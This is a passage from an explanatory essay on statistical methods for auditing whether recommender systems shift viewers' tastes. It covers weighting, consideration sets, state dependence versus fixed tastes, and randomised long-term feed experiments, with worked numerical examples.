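Wang notes that the assumption of a common rule fails if a platform deliberately uses different rules in different markets, for instance in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a system on separate groups of users. Large platforms run such tests all the time. The rule could also vary unintentionally if the recommender predicts tastes more accurately in cities where it has more data.

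The assumption that menus depend only on the predicted choice is especially doubtful for a recommender that benefits from changing viewers' tastes. Two viewers might both pick football from a menu today, while one is much more likely than the other to acquire a taste for cooking. A system that maximises watch time over a month could do better by showing them different menus. The method could therefore fail in the case that an audit is meant to detect. Wang leaves recommenders that learn from earlier choices to future work. These include almost any recommender retrained on its own log.

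### Using what the platform knew

Tomlinson and colleagues need only one market, but they also need information about the people in it. People who match on the facts the recommender used to assign menus saw different menus only by chance. An analyst who has those facts can therefore weight each choice by one divided by the probability that a person with the same facts would see that menu.

In the delivery example, suppose the log includes each customer's order history, which reveals who loves sushi. The five sushi lovers who saw the short feed each had a 0.1 chance of seeing it, so each counts as ten people. The 45 pizza lovers who saw it each had a 0.9 chance, so each counts as 10/9. Both groups now count as 50 people, and Aki's share on the short feed is the correct 50 per cent.

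This weighting method works only if every kind of person had some chance of seeing every menu. A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring videos breaks that condition. Very small chances are also a problem, because a viewer who had one chance in a thousand of seeing a menu would count as a thousand people. Putting the facts about each person directly into the utility formula avoids the weights, but those facts must then account for people's tastes completely, which Tomlinson and colleagues consider harder to achieve.

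Unweighted data on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia suggested that users cared a great deal about price. Weighting the data made their estimated dislike of high prices much weaker. A likely reason is that the search results already matched what each user wanted in location and quality, so the cheapest hotel was often the best choice. With a random set of hotels, other features would have mattered more.

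In two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work or to the shops, how much people liked each option seemed to depend on which others were available. Tomlinson and colleagues found that these effects were no longer statistically significant once the model included facts about the respondents. The people who prepared the data had listed walking as an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car at home. In the Expedia data, however, some of the effects remained after both adjustments.

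A platform's own analysts have the best chance of meeting the requirement, since they can see what the recommender uses. But Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, point out that a platform can record the necessary facts and still not use them. Simplifying a model's inputs, running A/B tests and dividing a recommender into modules can each leave out something that influenced both the menu and the choice. An auditor would therefore need the inputs of every stage, including the one that selected the candidates for ranking.

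Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using 35 days of viewing by about two million US members, with about 7,000 titles available. Their model adds a bonus to a title's utility when the title is among a member's recommendations. They assume that, given what the recommender knew about the member and the title, the remaining variation in recommendations is unrelated to preferences, partly because Netflix randomises some recommendations to explore.

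They then compared how likely a member who received a recommendation was to watch the title with how likely an average member was to watch it without one. The members who got the recommendation were already more interested in the title, and this explains 51.3 per cent of the gap. Another 41.9 per cent arises because a recommendation raises their probability of watching by more than it would raise an average member's. The remaining 6.8 per cent is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average member.

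This division separates a member's current interest from the effect of the current recommendation. But the model estimates a member's "intrinsic" preferences from everything the member has watched so far, so it does not distinguish original tastes from tastes that earlier recommendations created. If months of recommendations had given someone a taste for crime dramas, the model would treat that taste as intrinsic.

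### When the menu is uncertain

All these methods rely on an accurate record of each menu, which platforms don't always have. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines six months of logs from a news app. The logs cover one layer of recommendations and do not include every article users might have seen elsewhere in the app. Users could also revise their stated interests, but the app kept only the latest version. Even a complete record of what was on screen would not show what users noticed.

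Economists call the options a person considers the "consideration set". One way to recover it is with instruments, which are variables that affect one part of a decision but not another. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, prove that an analyst can recover both preferences and hidden choice sets with two kinds of instrument, one that affects only what people want and one that affects only which options they have. If either is missing, their general model has more than one solution.

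They apply the method to kidney dialysis clinics in California. The distance to a clinic affects how much a patient wants to go there, but they assume it does not affect whether the clinic will accept the patient. Having unusually many patients makes a clinic less likely to accept new ones, but they assume it does not affect how much patients want to go there. They estimate that patients have only a 59.1 per cent chance of acceptance at their first choice. An analyst who ignored this would conclude that the largest clinics are also the most popular.

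On a video platform, a brief technical fault that hides some videos at random could serve as the instrument for menus. A suitable instrument for preferences is harder to find, because almost anything that predicts what people want is useful to the recommender and so likely to affect the menu too. For example, a wet weekend might make people want cooking videos, but a recommender that reacts to recent clicks would soon show them more cooking videos.

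Repeated choices can take the place of instruments. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, reason that a shopper who keeps buying one of the same two cereals is probably considering only those two. With at least three choices per person, they can recover both the hidden sets of options people consider and their preferences, even if the two are related. They assume that each person's set stays the same and that everything in it has some chance of being chosen. They also need either a long series of choices or a small number of possible sets, so that different sets produce distinguishable buying patterns.

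Their main result also assumes that, among people with the same set of options and the same recorded characteristics, one choice does not affect the next. Tastes may still change over time, for example with the seasons, but not because of what a person chose before. This assumption fits cereal purchases better than a feed, where the options change at every visit and watching one cooking lesson may make another more appealing.

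*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) makes much weaker assumptions. It allows any process to determine the sets of options people consider, and any relationship between those sets and preferences, as long as each set contains a minimum number of options. The minimum is needed because a person who considers only one option reveals nothing about her preferences by choosing it. With assumptions this weak, the data usually yield a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer.

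### Recommendations that raise utility

*Frame-dependent Random Utility* assumes that every item is always available and models a recommendation or a "best-seller" label as a boost to the item's utility. The boost can be zero but not negative, and it can vary between people and items. A recommendation here can change how people rank the options, whereas in Wang's example it only changed which options they saw.

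Choice data can contradict the model. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose item A when nothing has a label, 45 per cent when only B or only C has one, and 10 per cent when both do. Labels on B and C should lower A's share, but 10 per cent is too low. Each label alone draws 25 per cent of people away from A. Under the model, labelling both can draw away only people whom one of the labels would have drawn away by itself. That is at most 50 per cent, so at least 20 per cent should still choose A.

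A version based on the logit formula also gives the size of the boost. Suppose a cooking lesson gets 20 per cent of choices when nothing is labelled and 50 per cent when it is the only labelled item. If the weights of all the items add up to 1 without labels, the lesson has a weight of 0.2 and everything else has 0.8. For the lesson to get half of all choices, its weight must rise to 0.8, so the label adds 0.6. Data on choices with no labels, and with a label on one item at a time, are enough to find every boost.

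These calculations assume that the mix of people is the same whichever items have labels. If the platform mostly labels cooking lessons for people who already like cooking, the rise from 20 to 50 per cent could come entirely from targeting. Assigning labels at random would solve that problem, but in the model the boost would still last only as long as the label is there, so the model cannot represent a viewer who has seen so many recommended cooking lessons that she now wants them without any label.

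## Can repeated choices show that a taste has changed?

Even a log of the same viewers' choices over months, which looks like better evidence of changing tastes than pooled shares, can leave the cause of repeated choices unclear. Suppose people who watched a cooking lesson yesterday are far more likely than others to watch one today. The lesson may have given them an appetite for more, or they may have liked cooking all along. The economist James Heckman drew this distinction around 1980 while studying employment, where people who have been out of work once are more likely to be out of work again. He used "state dependence" for an effect of past experience on present behaviour, and "heterogeneity" for lasting differences between people that the observer cannot see. Both make choices persist, but a feed full of cooking lessons can turn football fans into cooking fans only if there is some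 state dependence.

### Pólya's urn

An urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows that the two explanations can make identical predictions. Each viewer starts with an urn holding one football ball and one cooking ball. Every evening she draws a ball at random, watches a video of that genre, and puts the ball back along with another of the same genre, so her tastes change with every choice. She picks football on the first evening with probability 1/2. If she does, the urn holds two football balls and one cooking ball, so she picks football again with probability 2/3. If A stands for football and B for cooking, the sequence AA has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and AB has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. By symmetry, BB has probability 1/3 and BA has probability 1/6.

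A population whose tastes never change can produce the same four shares as the urn. Suppose each viewer picks football with her own fixed probability p every evening, whatever she watched before, and p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. The share of viewers who choose AA is the average of p², which is 1/3. The share who choose AB is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The shares for BA and BB are again 1/6 and 1/3.

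Watching for longer doesn't help. Take any sequence of n choices in which a viewer picks football k times. Each time she draws a football ball, the urn holds one more of them than at the previous football draw, so these draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × k to the top of the probability. The cooking draws contribute 1 × 2 × … × (n − k), and the total number of balls, which goes on the bottom, rises from 2 to n + 1. The probability of the sequence is therefore

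k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

This is also the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ when p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. So even with infinitely long logs from infinitely many viewers, an analyst could not tell the population with changing tastes from the one with fixed tastes.

The app could distinguish the two populations by picking some viewers at random and offering them only football on the first evening. With the urn, each of these viewers gains a football ball and picks football on the second evening with probability 2/3. With fixed tastes, they pick football with probability 1/2 on average, because the restriction doesn't select for viewers who like football. In the ordinary log, viewers who chose football first choose it again 2/3 of the time in both populations. With fixed tastes, this happens because most people who freely choose football like it.

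### History as evidence and as cause

Economists have built random utility models around each explanation. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) lets people's utilities change over time in any random way, as long as past choices don't influence the changes. Choices will still appear to depend on history. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat in 2016, because the earlier vote is evidence of political preferences that tend to last.

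*Consumption Dependent Random Utility* (Turansick, 2025) adds a causal effect of choices on later tastes. Each person picks her favourite from a first menu and then draws a new ranking, whose probabilities can depend on her old ranking and on what she picked. The model covers habits and learning what one likes by trying it.

A small example shows how the data could distinguish the two kinds of model. Suppose there are three equally large groups of viewers. Football fans rank football first, then news, then cooking. News fans rank news first, then football, then cooking. Cooking fans rank cooking first, then football, then news. On Monday, a random half of each group chooses between football and cooking, while the other half chooses among football, cooking and news. On Tuesday, everyone chooses between football and news.

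If nobody's ranking changes, football gets two thirds of Tuesday's choices whichever menu people had on Monday. But the people who watched football on Monday differ between the halves. With the short menu, they include the news fans, who had no news to watch, so only half of Monday's football viewers choose football again on Tuesday. With the long menu, Monday's football viewers are all football fans, and they all choose it again.

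Suppose instead that viewers move whatever they watched on Monday to the top of their ranking. In the short-menu half, the news fans watch football on Monday and stay with it on Tuesday, so football gets all of Tuesday's choices. In the long-menu half, football still gets two thirds. In both halves, everyone who watched football on Monday chooses it again.

When menus are assigned at random, fixed tastes cannot make whole groups with different earlier menus differ in their later choices, so such a difference is a sign that the menus changed what people want. A difference among people who made the same first choice from different menus usually means that the menus sorted them by lasting taste. Turansick calls the absence of this second difference "choice set independence" and proves that it holds when later preferences depend on the first choice and on nothing else about the person.

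Turansick's general model, which allows for both lasting tastes and effects of past choices, satisfies two other conditions. One extends the Block-Marschak inequalities to pairs of choices. The other, "marginality", requires that Monday's choices do not vary with Tuesday's menu. A personalised feed violates marginality because what a viewer watches on Monday helps determine what the app offers her on Tuesday.

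Frick and colleagues add a test for the effect of seeing an option without choosing it. Suppose that adding news to Monday's menu leaves football's share unchanged. In a random utility model, an extra option can only draw people away from football, so the same people must have chosen it from both menus. Their choices on Tuesday should therefore be the same whichever menu they saw on Monday. If they are not, the news report has influenced people who passed over it. Psychologists call this the "mere exposure effect", and Frick and colleagues show that no model of the kind they study can produce it. The test matters for feeds because viewers scroll past far more videos than they watch.

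Frick and colleagues also consider people whose first choice determines their next menu. For example, parents who choose a school also determine their later options for after-school care, so different kinds of parents face different menus, much as they do with targeting. If the school with the longer list of options allocates places by lottery, the losing applicants' choices can show what the winners would have chosen from the shorter list, but recommenders seldom provide such a lottery.

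*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) presents the most recent of these models, in which an observer uses people's past choices to estimate what they want, and this estimate then influences what they want next. The paper's example is a financial market, where investors watch other people trade, infer the mood of the market, and become more or less willing to take risks. A recommender can create a similar loop because its estimate of a viewer's tastes determines the feed, which may then change those tastes.

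Pramanik proves that no dynamic random utility model can generate choices with this kind of feedback. The theorem is hard to use as a test on a log because its definition of feedback compares what the same mix of people would choose under two different estimates of their preferences. The history that occurs has only one estimate, which matches the actual mix, so the log alone does not contain the comparison.

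### Cancelling out fixed tastes

In the urn model, the order of a viewer's choices carries no information. The sequences AABB and ABAB, for example, both have probability 1/30. If watching football instead makes the viewer more likely to choose it the next evening, but not after that, long runs of one genre will be more common than frequent switches, and the order becomes evidence of habit.

The dynamic logit model includes such a boost. In the version that Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, apply to shopping data, the probability that a person chooses option j is

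Pⱼ = exp(γⱼLⱼ + βxⱼ + aⱼ) / (sum over all options k of exp(γₖLₖ + βxₖ + aₖ))

Lⱼ is 1 if she chose j last time and 0 if she did not, xⱼ is a recorded feature such as the price, and aⱼ is her lasting taste for j. The γ terms measure state dependence and the a terms capture heterogeneity. An analyst can't simply estimate every person's a terms, because each estimate would rest on a handful of choices, and the errors would distort the estimate of γ no matter how many people were in the data.

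The alternative is to find comparisons in which the a terms cancel. Suppose there are only two genres and no recorded features. Let a be a viewer's lasting taste for football relative to cooking, and γ the extra advantage that football has when she watched it last time. Among viewers who start with football, compare those who continue with football, cooking, cooking and those who continue with cooking, football, cooking. With F for exp(a) and G for exp(γ), the probabilities are:

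Football, cooking, cooking = FG/(1 + FG) × 1/(1 + FG) × 1/(1 + F)

Cooking, football, cooking = 1/(1 + FG) × F/(1 + F) × 1/(1 + FG)

Dividing the first line by the second gives G, regardless of the viewer's taste. If the first continuation is twice as common as the second, then G = exp(γ) = 2 and γ is about 0.69. Gary Chamberlain developed this approach to dynamic models in 1985.

The method can produce both false negatives and false positives. It would find no state dependence in the urn, where every choice affects the next, because the two sequences are equally common there. A taste that builds steadily over months may resemble the urn more than a one-evening boost, so the method could miss it too. The method would also find a habit where there is none if viewers had football moods that lasted several evenings, because the model assumes the random part of utility is independent across choices.

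Recorded features such as price make the comparison harder because they may differ between the evenings being compared. Dano and colleagues address this using at least three choices after the first. They compare the probability of a household's sequence of purchases with the probability of the same purchases in a different order, keeping each period's prices and previous purchase unchanged. The household's lasting tastes affect these probabilities only through how often it bought each drink, which reordering does not change. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore depends on habit and price, but not on the household's tastes.

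With three choices, this gives an equation for each drink. If each household is weighted by its ratio, the share buying cola in the second period must equal the unweighted share buying cola in the first. The analyst looks for the values of γ and β that make these equations hold. Tastes can follow any pattern and can be related to prices and to the first purchase.

Dano and colleagues applied the method to 47,933 purchases of soft drinks by 8,100 American households in 2019. They grouped the drinks into five types, and in 59 per cent of cases a household bought the same type as last time. A model that accounted for lasting tastes only through income, household size and race gave habit coefficients of about 1.5 to 2.5. The new method gave 0.02 to 0.29. For cola, the estimate fell from 1.53 to 0.14. In the logit formula, this means that having just bought cola multiplies its weight by 1.15 instead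 of 4.6. If only the last purchase matters, as assumed in the model, most of the apparent habit was lasting taste. For citrus and "other" drinks, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

### When the feed responds to choices

The method of Dano and colleagues requires "strict exogeneity", which means a person's past choices do not affect the later values of the recorded features. This is reasonable for the soft-drink data, because one household's purchases hardly influence the average price in its region. On a personalised feed, the recorded features would include what the app promotes to each viewer, which depends partly on her earlier choices.

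Recording the promotions does not solve the problem, because later promotions depend on earlier choices. Suppose an app always promotes the genre that the viewer watched last. An analyst who has the whole history of promotions can infer each choice from the next day's promotion. Given that history, the viewer's choices are certain, whatever her tastes, so the logit formula no longer describes them. A real recommender responds less mechanically, but its later menus still contain information about earlier choices, and the method assumes they contain none.

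Shin (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, examines how much an analyst can recover when a feature responds to past choices. Applied to a feed, the model has a viewer who watches or skips a cooking lesson each day, and an app that may or may not promote cooking that day. The app's rule for promoting cooking can differ between viewers, and the analyst need not know it. But each viewer's rule must stay the same over time, and today's promotion can depend only on yesterday's promotion and yesterday's choice.

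Under these conditions, an analyst can recover the effect of yesterday's choice from three choices after the first. For example, some viewers skipped cooking before the log's first promotion, and the app then promoted it to them three days in a row. Some of them skip, watch and watch, while others watch, skip and watch. In both cases the app has responded once to a skip and once to a view, each time by promoting cooking again. Its unknown rule therefore contributes equally to the probabilities of both sequences, as does the viewer's taste, so the ratio of those probabilities depends only on the strength of the habit.

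Such comparisons cannot measure the effect of promotion, however long the log is. If two histories match closely enough to cancel the viewer's taste and the app's rule, she watched the same number of promoted lessons in both, so the effect of promotion cancels too. For a simpler model without habit, Shin proves that no calculation from the observed probabilities can determine this effect.

Shin proposes two assumptions, either of which would solve this problem. The first is that today's promotion depends on yesterday's choice but not on yesterday's promotion. Among viewers who have just watched cooking, an analyst can then compare how many watch a promoted lesson and then skip an unpromoted one with how many watch an unpromoted lesson and then skip a promoted one. The ratio between these two numbers gives the effect of promotion. The second assumption is that the first promotion and the first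 choice are both unrelated to the viewer's tastes and to the app's rule. A platform could randomize the first promotion, but a viewer's first free choice will normally reflect what she likes.

Neither repair suits a large recommender, which uses far more than the last choice and changes its rule whenever engineers retrain it. For the same reason, the encouraging result about habit applies only to a much simpler system. An auditor who used these methods on a platform's log might show that choices persist more than fixed tastes can explain, but could not be sure whether the viewer or the recommender caused the persistence.

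### What shopping data have shown

Most of the evidence on habit comes from supermarkets, because a shopper's last purchase rarely changes the prices she sees next. In a 2010 paper, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi studied purchases of orange juice and margarine. Even with a model that let tastes vary very flexibly between households, they found that buying a brand made a household more likely to buy it again. When they shuffled the order of each household's purchases and estimated the model again, the effect fell to around zero. Shuffling would have made little difference if the effect had come from poorly modelled differences in taste. They also found that the pattern fit brand loyalty better than learning about quality or the effort of searching for alternatives.

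Estimates of state dependence are sensitive to when the data begin. A household's first recorded purchase is usually not its first purchase, and tends to be a brand the household already likes, perhaps after years of buying it. A model that treats this starting point as unrelated to taste will attribute some of the effect of taste to habit. In 2020, Simonov, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi found that common ways of handling the first purchase could bias estimates of state dependence by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. Logs that begin when a viewer joins an app reduce this problem, but the viewer already has tastes formed elsewhere.

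Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, study what purchases can show without the logit formula. They define habit by what a shopper would buy after different past purchases. With two brands, A and B, a shopper has a habit at a given moment if she would buy A after buying A, but B after buying B. If she would buy A in either case, she prefers A.

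Suppose one shopper buys brands A, A, A and another buys A, B, B. At the second purchase, the first shopper repeats A, perhaps from habit, while the second switches and so cannot be following a habit. The share of habitual shoppers is therefore between 0 and 1/2. At the third purchase, both repeat their last brand, so the share could be anything from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two purchases, the share is between 0 and 3/4. The lower bound can always be zero because the data never show what a shopper would have bought after a different last purchase. Kong and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of brands and any length of record, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

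Past prices can supply the missing comparison. Suppose that at the second purchase B was expensive for the first shopper but cheap for the other, and at the third it was cheap for both. Let each shopper stand for a large group, and assume that past prices affect a purchase only through what people bought before. The two groups should then have the same mix of dispositions at the third purchase. Everyone in the second group bought B again after buying B, so neither group contains people who would always buy A. Everyone in the first group bought A again after buying A, so neither contains people who would always buy B. Every shopper must therefore be following a habit at the third purchase.

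Real prices give less decisive evidence. Kong and colleagues studied eight kinds of packaged goods, from coffee to toothbrushes. In each, past prices alone gave a lower bound above zero on the share of shoppers with a habit for the leading brand. They then also assumed that the mix of dispositions stays constant over time and that, among people with the same earlier purchase, those who bought a brand last time are at least as inclined to buy it now as those who did not. The resulting bounds put the share of shoppers with a habit between 10.8 and 72.2 per cent across the eight categories.

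An auditor of a recommender could not safely use this method, because the mix of dispositions changes if a feed gradually shifts what its viewers want. Past prices also have no obvious equivalent on a feed, since whatever changed yesterday's choice is likely to change today's menu as well. Finally, Kong and colleagues measure habit as a reluctance to switch from the last brand. They distinguish this from the slower formation of a taste for a brand, and a viewer could have one without the other.

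Even in supermarkets, price changes may be a weaker test than they seem. In a 2023 paper, Julia Levine and Stephan Seiler studied purchases of bottled water in American stores before and after hurricanes. When a hurricane approaches, people stock up, shelves empty, and some households have to buy a brand they would not normally choose. If a purchase creates a habit, these households should keep buying the new brand for a while. Instead, they returned to their usual pattern as soon as the hurricane had passed, and Levine and Seiler could not detect any state dependence. A standard choice model that relied on price changes did find state dependence in the same product category.

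Empty shelves provide more convincing evidence than discounts, since a hurricane forces people to switch brands for reasons that have little to do with their tastes, whereas people who switch for a discount choose to. The result gives some reason to doubt habits that analysts have inferred from prices, although brands of water may differ too little for anyone to become attached to one. The study is also weak evidence about tastes that change slowly, because one emergency purchase is much less exposure than months of a personalised feed.

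## What does randomising the feed identify?

A platform can measure the effects of its recommendations by randomising them, without relying on a natural experiment. Two designs answer different questions. In the first, the platform recommends a cooking lesson to randomly chosen viewers this evening and counts how many more of them watch it than other viewers do. This measures the effect of exposure on the present choice, which may be large even if nobody's tastes ever change. In the second, the platform gives randomly chosen viewers a feed heavy with cooking for three months, then tests whether they want cooking more than other viewers do. This measures the effect of a feed history on later choices, which is where an induced shift would appear.

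### Exposure and the present choice

The Netflix study by Zielnicki and colleagues measures the effect of exposure. In their model, the utility of title j for member i on day t is

Uᵢⱼₜ = Aᵢₜ · Bⱼ + Rᵢⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Bⱼ is a list of numbers describing the title's characteristics, and Aᵢₜ lists how much weight the member gives to each characteristic on that day. The model learns the characteristics from viewing data instead of using labels such as genre or cast. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the member's "intrinsic" utility for the title. Rᵢⱼₜ is the bonus from a recommendation. It is zero if Netflix does not recommend the title to the member that day. Otherwise it depends on the title and on its place on the homepage: the large "billboard" at the top, the top 25 titles or the top 100. The random part of utility gives the model its logit form. The member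 can also choose to watch nothing on Netflix.

The estimates for two million members rely on the recommender's random exploration. To check them, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. Each group had a favoured category, such as films or unscripted shows, and Netflix replaced a random selection of its other recommendations with titles from that category. The displaced titles lost viewers, who either watched other titles or watched nothing. The researchers calculated where the lost viewing went and compared the results with predictions from a model fitted only to the control group. The correlation was 0.86, which is good evidence that the model captures how a change in recommendations redistributes viewing over a few weeks.

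The study splits the consumption difference into selection (51.3 per cent), targeting (41.9) and exposure (6.8). As an example, suppose a recommendation triples a crime drama's weight in the logit formula. An average member's chance of watching it rises from 1 to 2.9 per cent. A keen member, the kind to whom Netflix would recommend it, goes from 10 to 25 per cent. The gap between the keen member with the recommendation and the average member without it is 24 percentage points. Selection accounts for 9 of these, because the keen member was already more likely to watch. Exposure, the effect on the average member, accounts for 1.9. The remaining 13.1 are what the paper calls targeting, the effect on the keen member beyond the effect on the average member.

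Both members in this example received the same bonus. The Netflix model also gives every member the same bonus for a given title and position, so members respond differently only because their starting utilities and alternatives differ. The 41.9 per cent therefore does not measure how persuadable people are.

A more serious limit for an audit is that the intrinsic term can include tastes that past recommendations created. The model calculates Aᵢₜ from the titles the member has watched so far, using a small neural network to weight them. It therefore treats such tastes as intrinsic, and the 51.3 per cent for selection can include them. The eight-group experiment does not settle this, because it tested predictions about current recommendations, not about where tastes came from.

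Zielnicki and colleagues also simulated other recommenders. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 per cent, recommending the most popular titles to everyone by 12 per cent, and a personalised method like those Netflix used a decade ago by 4 per cent. They decline to say how much members benefit from the current system, because a recommendation could raise viewing in several ways, with different implications for welfare.

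### How far a platform can steer

Effects of exposure can also show how much power a platform has over its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is some recorded behaviour of user u, such as minutes spent on cooking videos, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. The distance between them is positive whether the behaviour increases or decreases, and E is the expected value. Suppose an app could make only two changes. One would add 5 minutes of cooking videos to every user's day. The other would add 20 minutes for half of the users and take away 20 minutes from the rest. The app's performative power is 20 minutes, from the second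 change. Randomisation identifies the average effect, which for that change is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out.

Performative power is defined as a maximum over all the firm's possible actions, so the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues use the effect of display position to get such a bound. In a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21 per cent increase on the second slot's rate of about 0.0233. The firm could make such swaps for everyone, so its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048, provided that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks on.

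Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a later experiment in which a browser extension rearranged search results. Consistently moving the top result down could reduce its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. In their hypothetical example, a shopping site gets 80 per cent of its search traffic from Google, 70 per cent of that arrives while the site is in one of the top two positions, and the average effect in those positions is four fifths of 66 per cent. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, of the site's search traffic.

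Performative power affects a platform's incentive to steer its users. A platform can profit by learning what people already do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce a platform's prediction error by at most 4LP compared with learning alone, where P is the platform's performative power and L is how sharply the error responds to changes in the data. A platform with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering.

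Swapping two search results changes clicks immediately, without changing what people want. To apply the definition to preferences, an auditor would have to treat whole feeds lasting months as the actions, and define z(u) as what people choose afterwards when they all have the same options. Even then, a large value would not show that anyone was worse off. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a sign of potential harm and say that establishing actual harm needs further argument.

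### Two steps for a feed history

To measure an induced shift, a platform first assigns viewers at random to the feed under study or to a comparison feed, and keeps them there long enough for their tastes to respond. It then shows both groups the same test menu. The menu is needed because people with a feed full of cooking videos will watch more of them whether or not they like cooking more than before. The groups were alike at the start, apart from chance, and now have the same options, so a difference in their choices must come from their different histories. Without random assignment, a difference on the test menu would mostly reflect which viewers already liked cooking.

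*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a similar design, which Google's advertising researchers used to find out whether people learn to ignore adverts. They gave two groups different adverts, typically for about three months, and then gave both groups the same treatment. Any difference between the groups during this last stage, called the "post-period", comes from what they saw before. A similar stage before the experiment checks that the groups started out alike. The researchers found strong long-term effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

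They also tracked the change as it happened. Each day they showed the new adverts to a fresh random set of users who had almost always seen the old ones, and compared their clicks with those of users who had been seeing the new adverts for weeks. Both groups saw the same adverts that day, so a difference in clicks reflected their earlier experience.

For a personalised feed, giving both groups the same system is not enough, because the system has stored different data about each. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. For a week, the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10 per cent of users and changed about 0.25 per cent of what they saw each day. Their late-night use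 rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

By then both groups had the same recommender again, but their feeds differed. Over the next eight weeks, the treated group got 2.1 per cent more recommendations of celebrity entertainment than the control group, and 6.8 per cent more of gaming videos. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign had revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender adjusted. In support, they found that the categories that gained most in the feed tended to be ones that usually appeared alongside celebrity content, while live streams, which a separate system selects, did not gain viewers.

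That explanation fits the data well, but we cannot tell from the later viewing whether tastes changed too, because the two groups chose from different menus. A test menu for a personalised feed must not depend on anything the system has learned about the viewer. It can be one fixed list of videos, or a random draw from the same pool for everyone.

### From 30 to 40 per cent

Suppose the test menu has two items, a cooking lesson and an "outrage" video made to provoke anger. After three months, 30 per cent of the comparison group and 40 per cent of the treated group pick the outrage video. Assume the groups are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

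In a logit model, the difference between two options' utilities equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. The log-odds of choosing the outrage video over the cooking lesson are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 in the comparison group and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 in the treated group. If people's choices are equally noisy in both groups, the treated feed has raised the utility of outrage, relative to cooking, by 0.44.

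But three months of fast scrolling might have made people less careful about what they tap. As in the earlier example of better thumbnails, the utilities may be unchanged while the scale differs. Multiplying −0.85 by 0.48 also gives −0.41, so the same utilities with a scale about 52 per cent lower would produce the same 40 per cent.

A third item can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a news report joins the menu, and the comparison group now splits 56 per cent for cooking, 24 for outrage and 20 for news. The odds between outrage and cooking are still 3 to 7. The two explanations now predict different shares for the treated group:

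| | Cooking | Outrage | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Treated group, if only the taste for outrage rose | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Treated group, if only the noise rose | 44% | 29% | 27% |

A pure change of scale shrinks all the log-odds in the same proportion. The log-odds of news against cooking would therefore go from −1.03 to −0.49, and news would gain viewers even though the feed had not promoted it. If the only change were that people liked outrage more, the odds between news and cooking would stay the same, and news would lose viewers to outrage.

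The test can reject noise as the whole explanation but cannot confirm it. If news did rise to 27 per cent, people might be choosing more carelessly, or they might now like the three videos more equally, and the logit formula gives the same probabilities in both cases. The proportional rule also applies only to people who share utilities. If utilities differ across the audience, the analyst needs several choices from each person, or a mixed logit model, which allows for those differences.

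The rise from 30 to 40 per cent could even occur without anyone choosing differently. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, of whom 30 would always pick the outrage video and 70 would always pick the cooking lesson. The treated feed annoys 25 of the 70 so much that they delete the app. Of the 75 people who remain, 30 pick outrage, which is 40 per cent.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, show how easily such departures can mislead a platform. Using real click records from 41,768 users, they simulated a change that raised clicks at first but drove some people away. The change looked successful in the first week, and its long-run effect on those who stayed was close to zero. But it reduced the total value of future clicks across all users, including those who left.

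An auditor should therefore try to test everyone originally assigned to a feed, including those who have stopped using the app. If the auditor cannot reach the 25 leavers, their choices remain unknown, so the treated group's true share could be anywhere between 30 and 55 per cent, and the effect of the feed anywhere between 0 and 25 points.

### Learning or a new taste

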